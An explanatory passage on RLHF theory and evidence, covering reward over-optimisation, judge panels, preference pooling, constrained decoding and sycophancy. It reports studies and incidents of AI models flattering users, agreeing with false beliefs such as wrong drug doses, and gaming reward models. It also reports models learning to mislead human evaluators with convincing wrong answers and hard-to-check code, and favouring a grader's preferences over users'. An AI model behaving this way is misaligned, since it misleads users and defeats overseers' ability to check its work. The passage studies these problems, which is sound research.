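A larger β lowers that number quickly, to about 46 at β = 2, but it also magnifies every mistake in the reward, as it did for the wrong dose that labelers preferred. The reward gap of 5 is also hard to obtain. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it means that labelers reject the forbidden reply in more than 99 of 100 comparisons. If tired labelers pick it once in every 100, the best-fitting gap is 4.6 and the count rises to about 10,200.

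In real training, examples of an unwanted reply also become rare as its probability falls. With eight sampled answers per prompt, roughly what InstructGPT had, a reply with a probability of 0.01 appears for about 8% of prompts. At a probability of 0.00007, it appears once in about 15,000 answers, so the reward can do very little to lower it further. The probability can also rise again on unusual prompts, because training lowered it only on the prompts it used and similar ones.

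Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) note in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that if the base model gives a reply zero probability, so does every policy at a finite KL divergence from it, whatever the reward. Language models give almost any text some tiny probability, so the practical question is how much data it takes to learn about replies that the base model rarely writes.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove that when all the compared answers come from the base model, the worst-case error in the policy's parameters after n comparisons is at least of the order of √(C/n). C, their coverage number, is large when the base model rarely writes the kinds of answer that the ideal policy favours, and it can grow exponentially with the distance between the two. Leaving out constants, getting the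 error down to 0.01 takes about 10,000·C comparisons from the base model alone, but about 4.6·C with fresh comparisons from the policy as it improves. Even then, the first batch has to be about as large as C.

### What theory proves about new prompts

Developers train on a limited number of prompts and need to know how well the model will do on others. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on how far the trained policy falls below the ideal one in reward minus KL penalty, averaged over all prompts. With n training prompts, the bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), ignoring logarithmic factors, so four times as many prompts roughly halve it.

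The proof relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that the true reward is known, so it does not cover learning a reward model from labelers. It also assumes that the reward is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of numerical features of each prompt-answer pair.

The main assumption is feature coverage. The features of the possible answers to the training prompts vary in certain directions. The proof requires the features of any other prompt and answer to be a combination of those directions, apart from a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

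This assumption can easily fail in the hospital. Suppose one feature records how a dose depends on body weight, and every training prompt concerns an adult on a fixed dose. The feature never varies in training, so training gives no information about how much it should count. The answer to a question about a child depends on that feature, and 100,000 more adult prompts would leave the remainder just as large. The assumption is more plausible when new prompts come from the same mix as the training prompts, but a developer can't check it against everything people might type.

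The amount of training is another obstacle, because in this analysis the usual method of small updates on randomly chosen prompts needs about n⁴ steps to reach the n^(−1/2) rate. InstructGPT had about 31,000 prompts for this stage, which would mean nearly 10^18 steps. Real training may need far fewer steps, but the theorem doesn't show this. Li and colleagues tested their results only in simulations and warn that relying on the results in safety-critical settings could lead people to underestimate errors.

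Even with a shortfall of zero, the model would only match the ideal policy, which still writes the forbidden reply 6,800 times in 100 million.

No training method can guarantee true answers to every possible question. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) prove this in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. They number all the models in a family and all possible questions, then define the truth so that the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list therefore makes at least one mistake. Adding a second model as a checker doesn't help, because the checker is on the list as well.

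The theorem matters less to a hospital than it may seem to, because its proof defines the correct answers after the models are fixed and so doesn't show that a model will err on any particular real question. It rules out error-free answers when X is the set of all questions, but not when X is a smaller set. For example, a printed table can give the right adult dose for every drug the hospital stocks.

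### When a higher score means a worse answer

The bound from Li and colleagues assumes that the reward is correct. In practice, developers train on a learned approximation of people's preferences, and optimising hard against it leads to over-optimisation. Measuring this with human judges would take a very large number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of the judges.

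Researchers treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the truth and called them the "gold" reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller copies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. When they optimised a language model against each copy, the copy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

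With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two simple curves fit the gold score R, measured from a starting value of zero:

- best-of-N selection: R = d·(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d·(a − b·log d)

The constant a sets how fast the true score rises at first, and b sets how quickly the copy's errors reduce that gain. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the true score under best-of-N selection peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. At d = 5 the score is back to its starting value, and beyond that the optimised model is worse than the original. The reinforcement-learning curve also peaks and falls, but more gradually. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

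Copies with more parameters or more training data reached higher gold scores, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The KL penalty worked like stopping training early and didn't change how good the model was at a given distance from its starting point. That may also be why a penalty protected picture quality in Liu and colleagues' image experiments, since a penalised model ends training closer to where it started.

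Dropping the reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the overoptimization curve from reinforcement learning to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality.

### Larger reward models and panels of judges

Collecting more comparisons improves true quality only slowly. Aouad and colleagues model the quality of possible answers as random draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that the gain in true quality is at most the smaller of σ√(2K) and about σ√(2·log M), where K is the KL budget and M is the number of comparisons. The exact formula also includes the share of answers relevant to each prompt. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the best achievable gold score closely followed √(log M), which rises by only about 40% as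 M goes from 600 to 300,000.

The formula also suggests that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a policy that moves further than its data can support risks over-optimisation. The evidence comes from choosing among and reweighting sampled answers. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the formula on human preferences or on a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

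In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) varied the size of the judge on a creative writing task. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes for stories. Smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, learned from the gold judge and then supplied preferences for training a policy. For a policy with 4 billion parameters, the 14-billion-parameter judge gave the best result among judges that answer directly, so using a judge much larger than the policy helped.

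The gold ratings still fell after their peak in many runs. On a rating scale like the one used for chess players, policies trained by judges that reason before answering lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, while those trained by judges that answer directly lost 60. One 8-billion-parameter policy trained by a reasoning judge peaked around step 130 of about 460.

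A developer also can't choose a judge by its accuracy alone. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on fixed pairs of stories, but the direct judges produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. In one test, a version of a judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. Highly rated stories could also be similar to each other. In one run with a direct judge, 94% of the top-rated stories began with the same line.

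Using several judges works if they make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from the formula for the variance of the average error of J judges, each with error variance σ², when the errors of any two have correlation ρ:

σ²·(1/J + ρ·(J − 1)/J)

Averaging four judges cuts the error variance to a quarter if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, four judges reduce the variance only as much as 1.6 independent judges would, and a hundred only as much as just under 2.

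Disagreement among judges doesn't reveal the errors they share. If every judge overrates confidently stated doses by the same amount, their scores are identical to those they'd give if such doses really were that much better. Nobody can tell the two situations apart from the scores alone, so someone has to compare the doses with the leaflet. A theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) on why averaging reward models reduces the damage relies on the average coming close to the true reward.

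A rising reward does not guarantee rising accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model trained to solve maths problems, with a reward averaged over the verdicts of four models, including the one being trained. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single judge, and accuracy improved at first. With further training, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising.

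### Pooling people who disagree

Over-optimisation happens because the reward model copies the labelers' judgments imperfectly. If labelers disagree, even a perfect copy can be a problem, because there may be no single set of scores to copy. Suppose three people rank the short, middling and full replies about a drug:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse in a hurry | Short | Middling | Full |
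| Pharmacist | Middling | Full | Short |
| Student | Full | Short | Middling |

Two of the three people prefer the short reply to the middling one, two prefer middling to full, and two prefer full to short. No scores can reproduce this cycle, since short would have to score above middling, middling above full, and full above short. The Bradley–Terry formula fits best when it gives all three replies the same score. The ideal policy then leaves the base model's probabilities unchanged, although all three people have clear preferences.

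Pooling can also override a majority when there is no cycle. Suppose three labelers rank the replies short, middling, full and two rank them middling, full, short. Three out of five prefer the short reply to the middling one. But if every labeler compares every pair, the middling reply wins seven votes in total and the short one six, and the Bradley–Terry scores rank them in that order. The middling reply may be a sensible compromise, but nobody chose this way of compromising, and the result might surprise most labelers.

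Even if every labeler prefers one reply to another, the reward model may not. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat each principle in a written constitution as a voter, so that one voter prefers the more helpful reply and another the less toxic one. Building on a 2024 result by Ge and colleagues, they show that a linear reward model with the lowest possible training loss can give a higher score to a reply that is both less helpful and more toxic than another.

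Their simplest illustration needs only one voter. Two features describe each reply, and the voter's score is half the first feature plus all of the second. The reward model must also be a weighted sum of the features, but its weights are limited in size (their squares must add up to one). With numbers chosen to fit their construction, the best fit has weights of about 0.998 and 0.055:

| Reply | First feature | Second feature | Voter's score | Fitted reward |
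|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| R | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The voter prefers R to Q, but the fitted reward ranks Q above R. P is far from the other two replies, so two of the three comparisons depend almost entirely on the first feature. The reward model puts nearly all of its limited weight on that feature and gets the close comparison wrong. With several voters, no explicit limit is necessary because disagreement among them keeps the weights small. Large weights would make the model badly wrong about any voter who disagrees with its predictions.

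More flexible reward models don't remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy construct failures for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. Their proofs don't show how often real reward models fail this way.

If the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and the two replies are the same distance apart in every pair, a linear reward model respects unanimous preferences under some further assumptions. It can still contradict a majority. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead changes how the model is fitted, and its algorithm violates unanimous and majority preferences less often than an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry model.

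### Methods that bind more tightly

A developer who needs a firmer limit can build it into training, text generation, or a check on the finished reply.

**Expected-cost constraints** add a separate cost, such as 1 for a reply that contains a children's dose and 0 for any other. Training then maximises reward minus the KL penalty while keeping the average cost below a limit. HIPO, the instruction-hierarchy method with a threshold for obedience, works similarly. In the ideal case, the solution is the usual one with r replaced by r − λ·c, where c is the cost and λ is a weight that training raises until the average cost meets the limit. To reduce the probability of the forbidden reply in the earlier example to one in a million at β = 1, λ would have to be about 4.2.

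Unlike plain RLHF, this method specifies a property and a rate. But the limit applies to the average over the training prompts, not to each prompt. The multiplying factor is still positive, so the reply stays possible. If a learned model supplies the cost, training can exploit its errors as it does those of a reward model. Checking a limit of one in a million would also take millions of sampled replies. Another kind of constraint keeps the policy close to the preference data. *PIRA* (2025), a paper on reward models, says this approach limits over-optimisation but often leaves some of the model's learning potential unused.

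With **grammar-constrained decoding**, a program checks which tokens the rules allow at each step as the model writes, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the rest. If the hospital's rules allow only "I cannot tell" or a dose from an approved list, the assistant can't write anything else, though a length limit may cut a reply short. This is the strongest guarantee available for format, because it doesn't depend on the prompt or on how well the model was trained.

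The grammar doesn't guarantee the right dose, and it can make a wrong one more likely. Suppose the leaflet doesn't cover the patient, and the model begins with "The dose is" 90% of the time and "I cannot tell" 10% of the time. Without the grammar, it would continue "The dose is" with "not given here" 99% of the time and with a number 1% of the time. The grammar allows "I cannot tell" but forbids "The dose is not given here", so the model has to write a number after "The dose is", and the nurse gets a made-up dose 90% of the time. If the model wrote freely and we kept only the replies that the grammar allows, about 8% of them would contain a number. A grammar that also allowed "The dose is not given here" would not force the model to make up a dose.

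**External checkers** inspect the finished reply and can block it or ask for another. If a checker rejects every disallowed reply and the model tries again, the nurse gets a number only 8% of the time, and each reply takes about nine attempts on average. If code can test a rule exactly, such as a word count or a match with a table of doses, no reply that breaks the rule gets through. The model may still never produce an acceptable reply, in which case the nurse gets none.

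A checker that makes mistakes reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. One that misses 1% of forbidden replies would cut the 6,800 failures to 68 if its errors were unrelated to the model's. They may well be related, since both could miss a forbidden reply that looks harmless. A checker that wrongly blocks one good reply in a thousand would also block about 100,000 of the 100 million.

**Statistical certificates** measure a model without changing it. If a developer samples m replies to randomly chosen prompts and finds no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/m with 95% confidence. Certifying a rate below one in a million therefore requires about 3 million replies without a failure and an accurate way to recognise failures. GenCtrl's procedure for estimating which outputs a user can reach is a similar kind of certificate.

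Afrin and Shihab provide a guarantee for best-of-N selection with a panel of judges. If v bounds the spread of the panel's average error, the chosen answer's true quality falls short of the best available by at most 2√(2v·log N) on average. Picking the best of 64 answers instead of the best of 4 raises that limit by 73%. Estimating v is hard because it requires knowing the true quality. If a developer treats one stronger judge as the truth, that judge's errors look like errors shared by the whole panel. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two reference judges with unrelated errors, such as an exact checker and a separate model.

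Each of these certificates applies to one version of a model and one source of prompts. Updating the model requires a new test, and none of the certificates covers an attacker who searches for prompts that the test was unlikely to sample.

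## Does training for approval make answers truer or only more convincing?

Training for approval makes answers truer when the people or programs that score them can tell correct answers from incorrect ones and prefer a correction to agreement. Otherwise, it can make wrong answers more common or harder to spot. Much of the evidence concerns sycophancy, endorsing what a user states or implies even when it is wrong.

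Suppose the nurse types, "The starting dose is 50 mg, isn't it?", but the leaflet gives 25 mg. The assistant can agree with her or correct her, and a developer needs to know which response the training will make more common.

### When training increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues answer this for the idealised training described earlier, with the result that a behaviour becomes more common when it tends to come with a high weight, exp(β·r), among the base model's replies. For agreement, the result takes only a few lines to derive. Let A be 1 for a reply that agrees with the false belief and 0 for one that corrects it, so that the average of A is the share of agreeing replies. Write E for an average over the base model's replies. The average weight is Z = E[exp(β·r)], and the trained model's share of agreeing replies is E[A·exp(β·r)] / Z. Subtracting the base model's share, E[A], gives

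change in agreement = ( E[A·exp(β·r)] − E[A]·E[exp(β·r)] ) / Z

The expression in brackets is the covariance between agreeing and the exponentially weighted reward. Since Z is positive, agreement grows exactly when this covariance is positive and shrinks exactly when it is negative.

Because A takes only two values, the formula simplifies to

change in agreement = p·(1 − p)·(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the base model's share of agreeing replies, m₁ is their average weight and m₀ is the average weight of the corrections.

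Suppose the base model agrees with the nurse 30% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement 1.0 and correction 0.5. At β = 1 the weights are 2.72 and 1.65, and Z is 1.97. Agreement rises by 0.21 × 1.07 / 1.97, or 0.11, so the trained model agrees with her about 41% of the time. It would agree 54% of the time at β = 2 and 76% at β = 4.

When training is weak, the share of replies that agree with the user grows only if those replies score higher on average than corrections. Stronger training gives more influence to the few highest-scoring replies, which can reverse the direction. Suppose corrections always score 0.5, while nine in ten agreeing replies score 0 and the tenth, a particularly charming one, scores 3. Agreeing replies average only 0.3, and training at strength β = 0.25 slightly reduces their share, from 30% to 29.6%. Training at β = 1 instead raises it from 30% to 43%. A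 developer who checked only the average scores would expect training to reduce sycophancy.

### From labelers' choices to the reward

Shapira and colleagues trace the gap back to people's choices, from which the reward model learned its scores. Only pairs with one agreeing reply and one correction show which kind people prefer. For each such pair, they take the logarithm of the odds that a labeler picks the agreeing reply, then average over the pairs. If the Bradley–Terry formula can reproduce all the labelers' choices, agreeing replies have the higher average reward exactly when this average is positive. In the nurse's case it is 0.5.

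The average log-odds of choosing the agreeing reply can be negative even when labelers choose it in most comparisons. Suppose they pick it 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 1% of the time in the tenth, where it is plainly dangerous. They choose agreement in 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds is −0.09, so the reward model slightly favors correction. This happens because a few errors that almost every labeler rejects can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement.

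When the formula can't reproduce the choices exactly, a tilt towards agreement guarantees a higher reward for agreement only if it exceeds a margin that grows with the reward model's average error. If every choice probability is between 10% and 90%, a tilt of 0.5 is enough as long as the average error is under 4.5 percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. A labeler may find such a response more supportive without sharing the belief, or may share the user's misconception and take a correction for a mistake.

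If shared misconceptions are a large part of the cause, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but haven't tested, that collecting feedback from users about their own conversations produces more sycophantic models than using separate labelers.

### Testing the prediction

To see how often real reward models favour agreement, the team took factual questions from sets such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and added pressure from the user. In one version, the user suggested a wrong answer but admitted being unsure. In the other, the user doubted the model's answer and asked, "Are you sure?"

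For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 replies that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The replies that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged an answer than when the user suggested one.

That is a large share for questions with known answers, but the reward models scored corrections higher on the other 60–70%. The theory predicts that training would make a model less sycophantic on those prompts, and the results of best-of-N selection matched this prediction. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger sample raised the share of sycophantic replies on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and lowered it on the others. In a separate comparison on the full set of prompts, a model trained with PPO was more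 sycophantic than its supervised version.

The 128 replies were written under instructions to agree or to correct, so they may differ from what a model would write without those instructions. The measured tilt still predicted the direction of change in answers the model wrote without them.

### The smallest correction

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any reply that agrees with a false belief. With the notation above, the penalty they derive is

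λ = (1/β)·log(m₁/m₀)

or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀. In the nurse's case λ is 0.5. Agreement then scores 0.5, the same as correction, and the trained model agrees with her 30% of the time, as the base model did.

They prove that this correction gives the policy closest in KL divergence to what ordinary RLHF would have produced, among all policies no more sycophantic than the base model. But it doesn't make the model any less sycophantic than it was at the start, and a hospital is unlikely to accept a 30% chance that its assistant confirms a wrong dose.

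Using the penalty requires a detector that recognises agreement, including agreement expressed through emphasis or omission, and training may produce replies that the detector misses. The developer must also know which prompts contain false beliefs, because penalising all agreement would punish the assistant for confirming a correct dose. In 2024 Papadatos and Freedman showed that subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduces sycophancy under best-of-N selection. Shapira and colleagues had not yet tried their minimal version of the penalty in training when they published.

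### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A commercial product soon showed how a change in rewards can produce sycophancy. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

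OpenAI trains such models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and the weight on each signal shapes the result. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

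The weighted sums described earlier show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores correction 0.4 above agreement, and the thumbs signal scores agreement 0.6 above correction. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its weights.) Weights of 0.7 on the main signal and 0.3 on thumbs put correction ahead by 0.1, while equal weights put agreement ahead by 0.1. If the model starts out agreeing 30% of the time and β = 10, the first weighting cuts agreement to 14% and the second raises it to 54%. A developer can therefore lose control of this behaviour by changing only the weights, without intending to make the model flatter users.

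Thumbs ratings also come from users judging replies to their own prompts, which Shapira and colleagues expect to produce the most sycophancy. Their conjecture fits the episode but doesn't explain all of it, because OpenAI changed several things at once and reported no test that isolated the effect of the ratings.

OpenAI's tests before the launch generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The users' response was a poor safeguard because, like the new reward signal, it largely measured whether users were pleased. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' unease.

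Two days of monitoring after the release showed the problem. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. It promised to:

- add tests for sycophancy to its launch process
- treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the numbers look good
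- give more weight to hands-on testing
- let some users opt in to try models before release
- announce even subtle updates

### Is preference training the main cause?

Most researchers who discuss the cause of sycophancy blame preference training, but few have compared models before and after it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison for three families of open models whose developers released a version from each stage of training.

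They used three tests. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one when the user pushes back with increasingly forceful rebuttals. A test by Perez and colleagues measures how often a model sides with a user's opinion on politics, philosophy or language research, where 50% would be neutral. ELEPHANT measures how often a model protects the user's self-image, for instance by validating feelings or accepting a doubtful premise. All the figures are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

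| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
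| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Supervised fine-tuning raised it much more on the opinion and ELEPHANT tests, and on SycEval the base models were already the worst. Among the stages after supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 3's last stage, which used checker rewards, raised the score most, by 11.7 points on the opinion test.

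Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's activations that corresponds to sycophancy. Adding it made the models' replies more sycophantic, though the effect was tiny in OLMo 3. They then measured how strongly each dataset activated this direction. Examples from supervised fine-tuning and preference training scored about the same on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many from supervised fine-tuning. In all three model families, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning.

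This is consistent with Shapira and colleagues' formula, which describes how training changes a behaviour from a given starting level. When a model already sides with the user's opinion 92% of the time, p·(1 − p) is only 0.07, compared with 0.21 at 30%, so training can do little to amplify the behaviour further. From their tests, they also predicted that preference training would reduce sycophancy on many prompts.

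The experiment undermines the idea that replacing the labelers would cure the problem. In all three families, the preferred answers scored higher for sycophancy than the rejected ones, so the labels had the bias that Sharma and colleagues found. But most of the sycophancy was there before those labels were used.

Human preferences can't be ruled out as a cause, for two reasons. First, the models are small and were trained with DPO or a similar method, which has no separate reward model of the kind that OpenAI adjusted. Second, a sizable part of the supervised data came from larger commercial models that had been through preference training. The open models could have learned a preference for agreement from these examples, and Yang and colleagues had no way to trace it.

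### How sycophantic are the models of 2026?

The answer depends heavily on the test. *SycophancyEval*, the older test that supplied the questions for Shapira and colleagues, now detects little sycophancy. In a small run described in *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), 22 of 24 scores were 0%, on models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 nano. The researchers took this to mean that the test had become too easy, not that sycophancy had disappeared.

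Longer conversations give a very different result. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, had a language model play a user who presses for a preferred answer over five messages, adapting to each reply. A second model then judged whether the assistant had held to the evidence. Across 390 such conversations, these are the failure rates reported for five of the eight models tested:

| Model | Sycophantic conversations (%) |
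|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4 |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 26.2 |

The most common failure was giving up a sound position because the user insisted without offering new evidence. This occurred in a third of the conversations on average. About 94% of the failures the judge cited came after the first reply, which helps explain why single-question tests miss them.

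These rates overstate how often the models would fail in ordinary use. The researchers wrote the conversations to be difficult. They also built two versions of each one, and if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one version, they kept that one. This selection probably also makes DeepSeek's model look worse in the comparison.

A system prompt telling the models to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, to 3.1% in GPT-6 Astra and 7.4% in Gemini. So developers can recover a good deal of control without further training. But the answers also became colder. In 110 other conversations, the judge checked whether the assistant acknowledged what the user had said about their feelings or circumstances, and Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A longer prompt asking for accuracy and proportionate warmth cut Gemini's sycophancy to 24.9% with almost no coldness. Pulipaka and colleagues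 tuned this prompt on their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

Their distinction between warmth and agreement also applies to the ELEPHANT scores in Yang and colleagues' table. ELEPHANT counts emotional validation as sycophancy, so some of the high scores may reflect kindness worth keeping. A reply can sympathize with a nurse who is anxious about a mistake and still give the correct dose.

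Comparisons between generations of models show modest progress at best. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) scored 8,830 responses from eight Gemini models to adversarial prompts for sycophancy, on a scale from 1 to 5. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 1.43 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview 1.42, but scores rose sharply in the generation between them. More sycophantic responses also tended to be less truthful. Anthropic's automated audit, reported in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), gave Claude Opus 5.5 an average of 1.60 and Opus 5 1.77, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. The two scales measure different things, so they don't show which company's models flatter more.

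### Wrong answers that pass inspection

A model can mislead without agreeing with the user, by defending a wrong answer so well that the person checking it is convinced. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human feedback makes this more common.

The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem. They trained models with 7 billion parameters by PPO, using three rewards: a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, one trained on general preferences between chatbot answers, and, for programs, a check that the code passed the two simplest tests. This check imitated people in a pilot study, who had mostly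 checked programs by running two or three easy tests.

Then 35 freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged the answers about passages, and 10 students with programming experience judged the code. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong answer and how often they were wrong overall.

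| Task and training reward | Wrong answers accepted, before RLHF (%) | After RLHF (%) | All verdicts wrong, before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0 | 65.1 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | 46.7 | 70.2 | 40.8 | 48.2 |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6 | 47.9 | 31.3 | 45.7 |

People approved of the trained models' answers more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the reward, but the answers were hardly more often correct. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance after training. They used the full three minutes on passages both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's, so they weren't being lazy.

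Training changed the kinds of errors the models made. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which exposed the error. After training, its arguments were consistent, and the evidence it invented, such as statistics, was more believable. Its wrong programs were harder to read and avoided the mistakes that people look for first. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program from before training passed 58.3%, and the evaluators could easily see its error.

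Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness, given only when an answer was right or a program passed every test. Correctness improved, and people accepted wrong answers far less often than after ordinary training. On questions about passages, this model's explanations weren't especially convincing, and evaluators tended to say they were unsure. The better reward largely removed the effect, which suggests that the reward caused it rather than the training algorithm.

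### What a second look at the code found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) tried to build on this work and found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the passage task, the training software cut off each story after a few hundred tokens. They estimate that 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without the story.

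In those conditions a model can't learn to be right and the reward model can't identify a right answer, so the model can only learn to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training setup, the model answered about 98% of the questions with the same letter.

They then repeated the passage experiment with the general reward model, giving the full stories to both the model and the reward model. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed around 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, although the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. Access to the full stories therefore accounted for most of the improvement.

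Wen and colleagues defended both choices in a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argued that training software commonly shortens inputs and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They said they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people with limited time can't check a long document either.

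That defence is reasonable, but it changes what the experiment shows. The original paper presented the effect as a result of standard practice. Because the stories were missing, the passage experiments instead show what happens when neither the model nor its judge has the source. A developer could easily create that situation by accident, for example by asking labelers to compare drug doses without the leaflet, but RLHF does not make it unavoidable.

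The evidence from the programming task is less affected. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that training. They also did not repeat any of the human evaluations, so it is unknown whether people would still accept more wrong answers from a model trained with the full stories, though at 72% accuracy there would be fewer wrong answers to accept. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general risk, and they consider it more serious when developers train on feedback from users rather than paid labelers.

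### Siding with the grader

The models in Wen and colleagues' study could have learned persuasive habits without learning anything about who was scoring them. More capable models may learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A grader here is any automated process that scores the model's output.

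Reward-seeking is hard to measure because, as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves just like a well-behaved one. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the model had learned about its grader, in four steps:

1. They chose a harmless matter of coding style, such as whether to build a list with a compact expression or a loop.
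2. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and papers. These described a world in which the grader rewards one style and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
3. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies ordinary coding tasks, with no mention of the preferences, and compared how often each used a given style.

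If the first copy uses the compact style much more often than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the other party's. The test has to give the grader and the other party opposing preferences, because in early trials that described only one party's preference, models seemed to infer that everyone else wanted the same thing.

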